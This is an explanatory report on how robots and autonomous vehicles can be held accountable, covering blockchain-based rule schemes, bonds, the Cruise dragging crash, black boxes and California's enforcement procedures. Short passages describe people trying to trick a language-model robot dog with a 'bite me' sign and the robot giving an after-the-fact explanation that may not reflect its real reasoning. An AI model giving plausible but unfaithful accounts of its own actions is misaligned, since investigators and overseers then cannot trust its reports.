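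OpenMind's documentation lists the full set of rules, starting with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In order of priority, a robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself. It must also be kind and respectful, and stay at least 50 cm from humans "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". Many of Asimov's stories are about how his laws go wrong. On a public sidewalk, a delivery robot that had to obey humans would be easy to steal, and any passer-by could cancel the 50 cm rule by telling it to come closer.

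A sentence in a prompt is also a much weaker control than a sensor that cuts the motors. Zhong and colleagues write that the rules "strongly influenced, but not deterministically controlled" what the robot did. They usually ran the language model on a setting that lets its responses to the same input vary. Once, when they gave the robot laser readings of nearby objects so that it would avoid them, it turned towards them instead. When they asked why, it replied, as a dog, that it was trying to smell the dangerous object. They fixed the problem by adding context to the readings, such as that a nearby human "looks scared of you".

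The paper reports that the robot's behaviour was consistently safe and that the model often referred to the rules. Some members of the public tried to trick the robot by holding up a phone displaying the words "bite me", and it did not take them literally. But the paper does not give the number of trials or describe a comparison with the same robot without the rules. A modern language model told to act as a friendly dog might well have behaved safely without them.

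The blockchain only stores the rules, as a paragraph of text that anyone can read. If OpenMind changes the text, the earlier version stays visible, which is an improvement on keeping rules in a private database. But the blockchain can't show that a particular robot loaded the rules, let alone followed them. An operator could delete the part of the software that fetches them without changing the blockchain record. An inspector would probably learn more from OpenMind's open-source code and its plain-language logs of the robot's reasoning, if the operator handed over the logs.

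Even the storage has been less permanent than OpenMind's publicity suggests. Liphardt wrote on 14 October 2025 that OpenMind's robots download "immutable guardrails" from the Ethereum blockchain when they boot. OpenMind's documentation places the rules on Holesky, a network where developers test software before using Ethereum itself. Six weeks before Liphardt's article, the Ethereum Foundation warned in its *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025) that most of Holesky's remaining validators would shut down two weeks after a forthcoming upgrade. The foundation's *Fusaka Testnet Announcement* (2025) then scheduled the upgrade for 1 October, so Liphardt's article appeared just as the network was due to close.

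The documentation gives only the Holesky address for the rules, though OpenMind may have moved them since. When a download fails, the function that fetches the rules returns nothing, and the documentation does not specify which rules the robot then follows.

### Fabric's bonds and votes

None of this gives an operator anything to lose, so the proposals borrow two practices that many blockchains use to keep their participants honest. *Staking* means posting money as a bond, and *slashing* means losing part of it for breaking a rule. Ethereum's validators, who approve new entries in the ledger, stake money and can lose some of it if they approve two contradictory versions. Slashing works well there because the validator's signatures on both versions prove the offence.

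A robot that runs over someone's foot leaves no proof on a blockchain, so the smart contract needs an *oracle*, a component that supplies the blockchain with data about physical events. If that data is wrong, the contract will automatically punish the wrong party or nobody.

The Fabric Foundation wants to make the behaviour of machines "predictable and observable". *Crypto Asset Risk Disclosure* (2026), which the crypto exchange Kraken wrote to warn its British customers, summarises how the foundation's network is meant to work. An operator must post a refundable "work bond" in the network's token, ROBO, before registering a robot and selling its services. The operator can lose some of the bond for misconduct, as defined by the network's own rules. Checking everything every robot does would cost too much, so the network relies on validators who earn a bounty for exposing fraudulent work.

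Bithumb, another exchange, has published a partial Korean translation of Fabric's white paper, with a warning that it may contain errors. According to the translation, *패브릭 프로토콜(ROBO) 주요내용설명서(국문백서)* (2026), the bond grows with the capacity the operator declares for its robot, so demand for the token grows with the network's workload. This gives an operator a reason to declare less capacity. It also seems to tie the bond to how much work the robot does, when a regulator would care more about how much damage it could do. Token holders can add their own ROBO to an operator's bond, which lets the operator take on more valuable jobs. They share the loss if the operator is at fault, so they have a reason to choose operators carefully, and a large bond becomes a sign of a good reputation.

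The bond is security against fraud and poor service, which mainly hurt customers. Neither exchange's account of Fabric mentions setting aside any of the bond for injured bystanders. The value of the penalty also halves if the price of ROBO halves, and Kraken warns buyers to be ready to lose everything they put in.

Holders of ROBO can vote on the network's settings and on proposals to change it if they lock up their tokens for a time. Longer locks give their votes more weight. According to Bithumb, these votes are procedural and give no control over any legal entity. Investors receive 24.3% of all tokens, the team and its advisers 20%, and the Foundation's reserve 18%, for a total of 62.3%. The public sale accounts for 0.5%. In Chicago, by contrast, residents who dislike delivery robots can vote against their alderman without owning shares in an operator such as Coco.

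The Fabric white paper proposes a worldwide "observatory" in which members of the public would watch robots, rate their behaviour with a thumbs up or down, and earn rewards for useful criticism. These observers could notice patterns that an operator misses, such as a robot that always hesitates at the same crossing, but a thumbs down does not oblige anyone to reply.

Most of this is a plan. The white paper's timetable for 2026 started with robot identity, payment for tasks and data collection, and ended with preparations for large-scale use. OpenMind and Fabric describe modest tests. OpenMind has tried its rules on robot dogs in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the white paper mentions a test with the payments company Circle in which robots could buy electricity with a digital dollar. Robots can evidently read a rule from a blockchain and pay for their own charging, but neither test involved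 fining an operator for something its robot did.

### Symbiotic's undelivered laptop

Symbiotic has described in more detail how a penalty might work. Its software would hold the money, and Fabric would act as the oracle. A "Machine Settlement Protocol" would connect the two by turning evidence from GPS, cameras and laser sensors into a signal that a smart contract can act on. Humans, AI systems or other robots could check that evidence. Each network's operator would decide what counts as an offence.

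In Symbiotic's example, a company such as Amazon hires another firm's robots for overnight deliveries, and one of them malfunctions and fails to deliver a laptop. Nearby robots report the failure. The delivery robot's signed logs record its location, its scan of the package, a biometric check of the recipient and the handover. The protocol freezes payment to the robot's manufacturer while somebody analyses the logs. When the analysis shows that the robot was at fault, the contract takes money from the manufacturer's bond so that Amazon can refund the customer. The incident goes on the robot's record, and the manufacturer pays more for future bonds.

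This could be a sensible arrangement for disputes between large companies over parcels. The companies have agreed to the terms in advance, goods such as laptops have a known price, and there may be thousands of similar cases a year. An automatic rule that is slightly unfair in some cases might still suit everybody better than weeks of argument between insurers.

Symbiotic writes that "simple analysis of the log" can determine who is at fault, but a missing handover record shows only that the laptop didn't arrive. The robot may have broken down, a thief may have taken the package, the customer may have given the wrong address, or the operator may have skipped the maintenance. Symbiotic makes the manufacturer pay, even though the operator would be to blame for skipped maintenance. The example also gives the manufacturer no chance to object before it loses the money, and hearing objections is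 a large part of what makes insurance claims slow.

The analysis also depends on the log being true, and Symbiotic is candid about this. It compares the current system to a security camera that records "everything a robot claims it did". People still have to trust that the robot isn't lying and that nobody has tampered with its sensors. Symbiotic expects three technologies to improve matters as Fabric matures:

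- A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of the robot's processor. It would handle the sensor data so that someone who hacked the main computer couldn't alter the record.
- In *multi-party verification*, nearby robots and other sensors would check one another's reports.
- A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A hospital robot could prove that it delivered the right medicine without publishing anything about the patient.

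Symbiotic's conclusion that robots will then be unable to produce corrupted claims is too strong. A sealed processor preserves whatever data it receives, including images taken through a dirty lens. Observations from nearby robots are a better check, but on many streets the only other robots will belong to the same fleet, run the same software and make the same mistakes. A proof that hides the underlying data from a competitor may also hide it from an injured person's lawyer.

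### ETHOS: a registry, a jury and compulsory insurance

The most ambitious proposal, the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS), is for AI agents in general. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), who propose it in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, worry that a central regulator could exclude the public or come under the influence of the companies it regulates. They present ETHOS as a research agenda and do not report building it.

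Every agent would have an entry in a global registry and belong to one of four risk tiers. Agents in the top tier, which includes those for warfare and mass surveillance, would be banned. High-risk agents would need audits and continuous monitoring, moderate-risk ones would have lighter duties, and the makers of minimal-risk agents could certify themselves. Agents that passed their checks would receive certificates that nobody could transfer to another agent. If performance data showed a breach, a smart contract could withdraw the certificate or freeze the agent's deployment. A freeze would stop a delivery robot only if the robot's software checked for the freeze and halted the robot.

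Chaffer and colleagues give the oracle more attention than the robot companies do. Several oracles would report on the same events, and validators would compare their reports before a majority approved an entry. The validators would stake tokens and lose some for approving false data, whereas Fabric's main bond comes from the company whose conduct is in question. The stake gives validators a reason to be careful, as long as someone can later establish that they were wrong.

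Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) would control the rules. Their members, including governments, developers, auditors, civil society groups and users, would vote, and smart contracts would carry out the results. Experts might get extra votes on matters in their own field. This is fairer to outsiders than selling votes for tokens, but whoever decides who counts as an expert will have a good deal of power over the results.

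ETHOS is also the only one of these proposals with a developed process for hearing disputes. Anyone who objected to an agent's conduct would file a complaint on a public platform. Verifiers with a good reputation would check the agent's records, and the system could recruit jurors from the public and reward them for taking part. A smart contract would then carry out the decision, which might be compensation, a fine or a change to the agent's programming.

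Chaffer and colleagues imagine an agent that coordinates disaster relief and sends supplies to large cities, because remote communities are harder and more expensive to reach. They expect unalterable records to remove disputes over the facts, and the records might well settle where the supplies went. But the remote communities would complain that the choice was unfair, and the jurors would have to decide that for themselves. The jurors might do this quite well, as ordinary juries often do, but it would take argument and judgement, which smart contracts are supposed to reduce.

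Finally, ETHOS would create special legal entities for AI agents, with limited liability, and would make insurance mandatory. Insurance is needed because limited liability lets a victim claim only against the entity's own assets, which might be a single broken robot. A solvent insurer would back the claim, and for a serious injury it could pay far more than most operators would be willing to lock up in a bond. The requirement would be hard to enforce on-chain, because a DAO could refuse to register an uninsured robot, but only a city or state could keep it off the sidewalk.

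## Can an outsider find out what the robot did?

A permit office, a product-safety agency, a city and a smart contract would all need a record of what a robot did to assess its conduct. The best record is usually on the robot, which the operator owns. Regulators can demand the data, but they can fairly doubt evidence that the company under suspicion has collected, stored and selected.

The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service is the best test so far, because investigators reconstructed both the crash and what the company told each authority. Most of the detail comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) published both, and Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

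### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman crossed Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal and paused in the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car had started braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either.

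The dragging is much harder to excuse. The car stopped with the woman underneath it for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

From the car's logs, Exponent could trace the error step by step:

1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for collision detection had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane.
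2. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the impact as a side collision.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The response to this side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
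5. As the car dragged her, one wheel's rotation fell out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car.

Without that fault, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while searching for somewhere to pull over. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

### What Cruise showed to whom

Police at the scene could have impounded the car, which held the only full recording. Instead, they let Cruise take the car back in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise had nothing longer to give them at that point.

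At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman under it. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed this. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the day's meetings with officials began. According to an employee's notes, a senior company lawyer at a preparatory meeting called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

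| Authority | What it got from Cruise |
| --- | --- |
| NHTSA | A video call on 3 October in which the playback failed before the dragging; the full video that afternoon; two written reports that left the dragging out |
| California DMV | A showing on 3 October whose contents are disputed; the full video ten days later |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video on 3 October, played as many as six times |
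| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October that left the dragging out; the full video on 19 October |

Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting recalled playing the full video over Wood's poor internet connection. The DMV's officials recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. A forensic check of Wood's computer did not settle which account was correct.

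The DMV then asked in writing for nine camera views, starting a minute before the impact. Cruise instead showed about nine minutes of footage from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. A DMV official objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The remark suggests the DMV had seen at least some of the nine-camera video on 3 October, though not necessarily the end.

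The city's officials had no trouble with the connection. They noticed the second movement and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff said yes. The DMV later said it had learned of the movement from another government agency.

Reporters fared worst. Cruise's senior staff knew that the car had not stopped immediately after the impact, but the company kept telling reporters for hours that it had. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) calls the company's failure to tell reporters the whole truth the "undeniably egregious part" of the incident.

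### The suspension and the penalties

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road immediately and indefinitely. CBS News reported that the grounds included the cars' performance and misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. In November it recalled 950 driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

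In December the CPUC, the commission that licenses paid rides, ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, the commission imposed the legal maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission had gone without a full account. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

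The federal penalties concerned Cruise's written crash reports. NHTSA asks on its crash form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging. Cruise had given a paralegal most of the responsibility for the reports, and it filed the first about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to report every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to decide whether its service was safe enough to expand.

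Two months later, Cruise reached a criminal settlement in which it accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

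Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, a conclusion that has held up less well than its account of the facts. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers, but none of the regulators. Smith also points out that it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The review still made many embarrassing messages public, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for that.

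The three public penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the reported settlement with the woman. Losing the driverless permits hurt the company far more.

### Four properties of a record

An authority needs a record that is complete, unaltered, intelligible and available to it. The Cruise car's logs were detailed enough for Exponent to time events to a hundredth of a second, so completeness was not the main problem, and none of the penalties was for altering the logs. But Exponent relied on material from Cruise and wrote that it could not guarantee that this material was accurate or complete.

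Cruise's video was harder to understand than its staff assumed. It showed nine pictures at once, without sound, and the car dragging the woman was visible in one of them. Some officials at the DMV meeting reportedly looked away in shock after seeing her hit. The city's officials needed several replays and someone to answer their questions.

The worst failure was in availability. Cruise chose which part of the record each authority got, and each got a different part at a different time. A ledger that exposes later edits would have done little to prevent this, because every clip was genuine.

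NHTSA eventually discovered the false report by requesting and watching the raw video, which showed what Cruise had left out of its written reports. An agency that receives only a company's summary has nothing to check it against.

### What a black box would add

In 2017, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The Register's *Regulate, says Musk* describes a device that continuously records a robot's sensor data and relevant internal status, so that investigators can establish cause and responsibility after an accident. Winfield's principle is that investigators should always be able to learn the reason for a decision an AI made by itself.

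A bystander's video can never show the robot's internal status. In the Cruise case, a record of that status would have to include the side-collision label, the faulty lane edge and the command to pull over. A common log format would also help. Exponent examined the logs with a viewing tool that Cruise had built, and stayed in frequent contact with Cruise's engineers to understand them.

A California law from 2012 requires driverless cars to store sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging came after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed it.

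Flight recorders are useful partly because accident investigators have a legal right to take them from the wreck. If a black box goes back to the operator's depot, as the Cruise car did, outsiders still have to ask for the record, however good it is.

### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, deals more with whether people can understand the record. It defines transparency separately for several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators, because they need different information. For each group it sets levels from 0 to 5 that an assessor can test a system against.

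For ordinary users, the lower levels cover manuals and training material. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it just did something and, higher still, what it would do in another situation. For investigators, the levels progress to records of the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

A city could require one of these levels in a delivery robot's permit, which would be more precise than asking for "transparency". But the standard does not specify which level the city should choose, and it does not give anyone a right to see the data.

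### Crash reports and failure reports

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The third amended version took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, compared with the one day Cruise had, and moves many lesser ones to a monthly report. The extra time should produce better descriptions, and it removes the excuse that staff were still gathering facts. But a fleet with a dangerous fault could run for most of a week before the agency hears about it.

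These reports establish that a crash happened and what the company says about it, but they are less useful for finding dangers that have not yet caused a crash. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

California's crash reporting had a gap in 2023. Cruise concluded that the DMV's narrative collision form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and its car was on a deployment permit, so it sent the department a form with insurance details and no description of the crash. The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 expand collision reporting and add reports of system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles driven.

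Immobilisations are the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because the city may have its own record of a car stuck in a traffic lane, from a bus driver or a 911 call. System failures, which Covington describes as failures related to the driving task, may be visible only to the company. Hard braking is ambiguous even when the company counts it honestly, since a car may brake hard for a child or for a shadow. If hard braking per mile rose suddenly, the DMV would have a good reason to ask for the underlying recordings, but it couldn't tell from the rate what had gone wrong. The department can then send a "Preliminary Information Notice", which obliges the company to answer questions about risky behaviour and other problems.

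### Investigators who do not assign blame

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates inspectors who can secure the evidence themselves, which San Francisco's police did not do. They will have legal powers to demand information, enter premises and seize items. Under the Act, their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability.

The idea comes from aviation. An engineer may speak more freely to someone trying to prevent the next crash than to someone building a prosecution. Inspectors could also have carried out the independent investigation that California's regulators declined to order. But an injured person usually wants to know who was to blame and would still need a court for that, and prosecutors would still have to prove a lie like the one in Cruise's report. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so there is no record of how willingly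 companies cooperate.

| Remedy | Complete | Unaltered | Intelligible | Available to the authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical black box | Yes, if it records internal status and keeps running after a crash | Only if the operator cannot edit it | Partly, with a common format | Only if a law gives access |
| IEEE 7001 | More so at the higher levels | No guarantee | Yes, this is its main purpose | Only if a permit or law requires it |
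| Federal crash reports | No, they are summaries | Depends on the company | Yes | Yes |
| California's failure reports | No, mostly counts and short accounts | Depends on the company | As trends, not causes | Yes |
| UK inspectors | Limited to what the vehicle recorded and witnesses recall | Better, if they take the evidence early | Yes, with their own experts | Yes |

The black box and the inspectors are the best combination, because the box preserves the evidence and the inspectors can take it from the operator. Routine reports are still worth having because an authority can use them to decide where to look.

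### Why a log may not explain a choice

Exponent could explain the dragging because Cruise's collision software sorted impacts into categories that people can read, such as "front" and "side". The log showed that the software had chosen the wrong category and that the car had responded based on it.

Other parts of the same car were harder to inspect. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. When the Nissan hit the woman, the model did not predict that she would enter the Cruise car's path. An investigator can see in the data what the model predicted, but won't find a chain of reasoning that led to it.

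The problem gets worse in robots like those Gong and colleagues describe, in which a single model can turn camera images directly into actions. Such a robot may never produce a label like "side collision". Its log could hold every input image, every movement and every number calculated in between without containing a reason that a court could use.

Investigators can learn more by running the same software on the same recording and changing one thing at a time. If the robot stops when they erase a bright sign from the image, the sign probably mattered. These tests provide good evidence about what the choice depended on, although an edited image may be so unlike the robot's training data that the result misleads. They also require the exact software version and usually the operator's simulator, so an outsider again needs to be given access.

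Asking the robot is a poorer method. OpenMind's robot dog explained that it had turned towards an obstacle to smell it. A language model can produce a plausible explanation even when it doesn't match what happened inside the model. An investigator should check such explanations against the log, including those a robot gives to meet IEEE 7001.

An authority can often act without knowing why a robot behaved as it did. To suspend Cruise's fleet, the DMV only needed to know that a car had moved with a person underneath it. The reason matters more when a company says it has fixed the fault. Waymo identified a specific error behind its school-bus violations and corrected it, but the violations continued.

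### Privacy and trade secrets

A robot that records continuously films everyone it passes. In a home or care home it may capture far more. Gong and colleagues list people's identities, preferences and patterns of behaviour among the information robots can expose. A black box in every robot would be useful after accidents, but it could also create a surveillance network.

The usual safeguard is to keep the recording on the robot and overwrite it unless there is a collision or an authority asks for it. This removes most of the privacy risk, but a wheelchair user who complains a week after a robot forced her into the road would find the evidence gone. Keeping footage for a few days under strict access rules seems a reasonable compromise on a sidewalk, but much less reasonable in a bedroom.

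Companies can also invoke privacy when it suits them. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wanted the media to see only four seconds of video, to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Those four seconds showed the Nissan hitting her, and the Cruise car did not appear in them. Concern for the victim was a good reason not to broadcast the rest, but it did not justify withholding the video from a regulator or the victim herself.

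The published version of Exponent's analysis conceals much more than trade secrets that would help a competitor, such as a full description of how a car plans its route. Smith asks what Cruise could gain by hiding how many exterior views its cameras capture. The redactions also cover the software version, which is more serious because an outsider then can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software.

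Companies can keep information from competitors while still showing it to the authority, which answers most of this objection. The confidentiality contracts that the DMV promised for its outside experts serve this purpose. In November 2024, the CPUC set requirements for companies that want to keep deployment data confidential. Under arrangements like these, officials can read everything but the public gets an edited version, so the public has to trust the officials to notice what matters.

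The public version should at least include the sequence of events, the speeds, how the software classified what it detected, and the software version. Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, but it contains the first three, which are enough for anyone to understand why the car moved.

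## Who can contest a robot's action, and before whom?

On the night of 26–27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody at the wheel. *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (KGO, 2025) reports that they issued no citation because there was no driver. The department said online that its citation books have no box for a robot (Newsday, 2025).

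The officers saw the turn and stopped the car, but they had no way to hold anyone accountable for it.

A traffic citation is a challenge to a single action. Cities and residents may also want to challenge a company's permission to run robots at all, and a company may want to challenge a regulator's restrictions. In California, these disputes go to different bodies under different rules, and the company has the clearest rights.

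### The notice that replaced the ticket

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law may issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for vehicles in commercial service:

1. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged.
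2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
3. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
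4. The DMV may then demand more evidence, such as sensor data, the software's steering and braking commands, and audio and video of the stop.

In the third step, the company has 72 hours to forward the notice but does not have to explain itself. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, summarises this as a duty to "respond". The DMV reviews each notice, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the review and does not require the DMV to tell the officer the result.

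The regulation names no fine for the traffic violation, although news reports often call these notices tickets. The penalties apply to the company's permit, which may be restricted, suspended or revoked if the company forwards a notice late, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV also singled out repeated or severe violations. If the San Bruno car made the same turn today, Waymo would send the DMV a form and pay no fine, but the DMV could restrict its permit if it saw a pattern.

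A freeway ban could be a better deterrent than a fine. San Francisco can fine Waymo for illegal parking because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner and doesn't require a driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that the company got 589 tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo's service also grew in those years, so the figures don't prove that fines have no effect. But a large company can treat $115 as the price of a convenient place to stop, while it can't pay to keep using freeways it is banned from.

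Whether the notices work depends on what the DMV does with them, which outsiders can't yet check. No official count of the notices issued since 1 July seems to be public, but one should be possible, since California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test* lists the notices among the data that companies must now report.

The procedure can also fail if a notice goes missing. The company's 72 hours start when it receives the notice, because manufacturers pointed out that a mailed notice could take days to arrive. The California DMV concedes that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule, though the company must keep its address up to date and the place for notices accessible. After a traffic stop, the regulation does not require the officer to send the DMV a copy, so if a passenger takes the notice out of the car, the DMV may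 never learn of the violation. Requiring a copy every time, as the rules already do when there is no stop, would fix this.

Confirming that the software was driving is easy if the car was empty, but harder if somebody was behind the wheel. An earlier draft of the rules required an indicator that emergency crews could see from outside. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, complained that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" and dropped this requirement, leaving only an indicator inside the cabin. A 2025 state law allows but does not require manufacturers to fit turquoise lights that show when the system is on.

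Companies also have reason to dislike the system, because the regulation does not provide for a ruling on whether an alleged violation took place. A human driver who thinks an officer misread a sign can go to traffic court and win. A manufacturer can send the DMV its video, but it would get a hearing only if the department relied on the allegation to restrict a permit. Until then, the allegation could stay in the DMV's files.

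### What an injured person can claim

To get compensation, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi has to make a civil claim against the company. She can settle the claim or take it to court. A court is independent of both sides and can order the company to produce its logs and to pay her. An officer's notice of a violation can't force the company to do either, but it may help her case because it records when and where the incident happened and that the software was driving. The notice is only an allegation, so she would still have to prove the violation herself.

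California's permit rules make a claim easier to pursue. A manufacturer must show through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds that it can pay judgments for injury, death or property damage. It must also keep for three years the sensor data recorded before a collision, in a form that a commercially available tool can retrieve. An injured person in California generally has two years to sue, so the data should still exist when she files. She may need an expert to interpret it, but she shouldn't need the company's software to open it, which is an improvement on the Cruise investigation.

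A lawsuit is a poor way to deal with small harms. Suppose a robotaxi stops across a curb ramp, and a wheelchair user has to go into traffic to get around it. She isn't hurt and loses almost no money, so few lawyers would take the case. She could represent herself in small claims court, but the company would probably have the only detailed record, and the rule on preserving sensor data doesn't apply because there was no collision. Most of the incidents that Chicago residents reported to the petition against delivery robots were obstructions like this.

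A member of the public can report an incident to the DMV. A credible report, or even a post on a public website, is enough for the department to send the company a Preliminary Information Notice. The company must then provide whatever the DMV asks for, which may include video, the software version, the cause, and a list of all similar incidents. Because of that list, one person's complaint could uncover a pattern across the fleet.

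But the regulation does not require the DMV to investigate her report, tell her what it found or explain why it took no action. Any questions the company answers will come from the DMV rather than from her.

The DMV proposed fixed deadlines for those answers but dropped them after companies objected that they would not have time to investigate. It now asks for a "good faith effort" within a reasonable time, or sooner if it suspects an imminent hazard. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, called the extension "welcome" in its letter on the revised rules. A rushed answer may well be wrong, as Cruise's early statements were. But a "reasonable" time is hard to enforce, because the DMV must now argue that a company took unreasonably long before it can punish the delay.

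### Objecting to a company's permission

A city troubled by stalled cars may prefer to contest the permit, but the DMV's rules give it little help. A company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads it will use, its operating hours, its start date and a contact person. For driverless vehicles, the DMV must also wait 30 days after a public notice before approving the application. A city can write to the department during that time, but the regulation does not entitle it to a hearing or a reply.

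When the DMV refuses a company's application, it must send a written notice, and the company has 60 days to demand a hearing. These rules give no equivalent right to a city that thinks the DMV was wrong to approve an application.

The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, gives outsiders more opportunity to object. A company asks for approval through an "advice letter", and anyone can file a written protest, normally within 20 days. The company can reply, and then the commission or its staff decide. San Diego's public transport agency filed a protest in 2026 and received a written answer, but not the outcome it wanted.

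San Francisco had used the same procedure in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo applied to sell driverless rides citywide at all hours. The city wanted the companies to expand in stages and provide better data about their failures, but it did not ask for a ban. According to an account quoted in a California Assembly briefing, stopped cars blocked traffic lanes for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The reported failures were concentrated downtown, on bus and bicycle routes, at intersections, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. The true number of failures was probably much higher, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to see them, and many people would not think of calling 911 about a stationary car.

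On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one.

The city could read the applications, put its evidence on the record and get a written decision, but the commission judged passenger service, and most of the city's evidence concerned fire engines, buses and other traffic. The DMV had power over the driving but no protest procedure. A Cruise car's collision with a fire truck days after the vote slowed the expansion more than the city's months of objections, because it led the DMV to seek the cut in Cruise's fleet.

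Cruise lost its driverless permits that October, which made San Francisco's caution look wise. The case for holding Waymo back was weaker, since it kept its permission and went on to run a much larger service. But during the power cut of December 2025, stalled Waymo cars also blocked emergency crews, as the city had feared.

People can also file a formal complaint with the commission about a company it has already authorized. One complaint filed in March 2026 includes exhibits about Waymo and about rides for unaccompanied minors. The complainant normally has to allege that the company broke a law or a commission rule, so a complaint is of little use against a service that is lawful but a nuisance.

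The remaining option is to contest the rules while an agency is still writing them. California agencies must consider and respond to public comments on a proposed regulation, and both San Francisco and the industry commented at length on the DMV's proposal. San Francisco supported a plan to give every remote driver and remote assistant an individual permit. SFMTA also thought that these staff should be available to officers investigating a crash. The DMV kept the permit for remote drivers but dropped it for assistants, who will handle most of the difficult situations in a robotaxi fleet. Some of the changes the industry won were sensible, such as starting the 72 hours when a notice arrives. But commenting is easier for companies, which can pay staff to read every draft, than for a wheelchair user in San Francisco, who probably didn't know that a draft existed.

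### A company's right to a hearing

When the DMV gives its usual 30 days' notice of a restriction or suspension, the company has ten days to ask for a hearing before the order takes effect. The request alone doesn't pause the order, but the DMV must postpone the order if it fails to hold the hearing and reach a decision in time.

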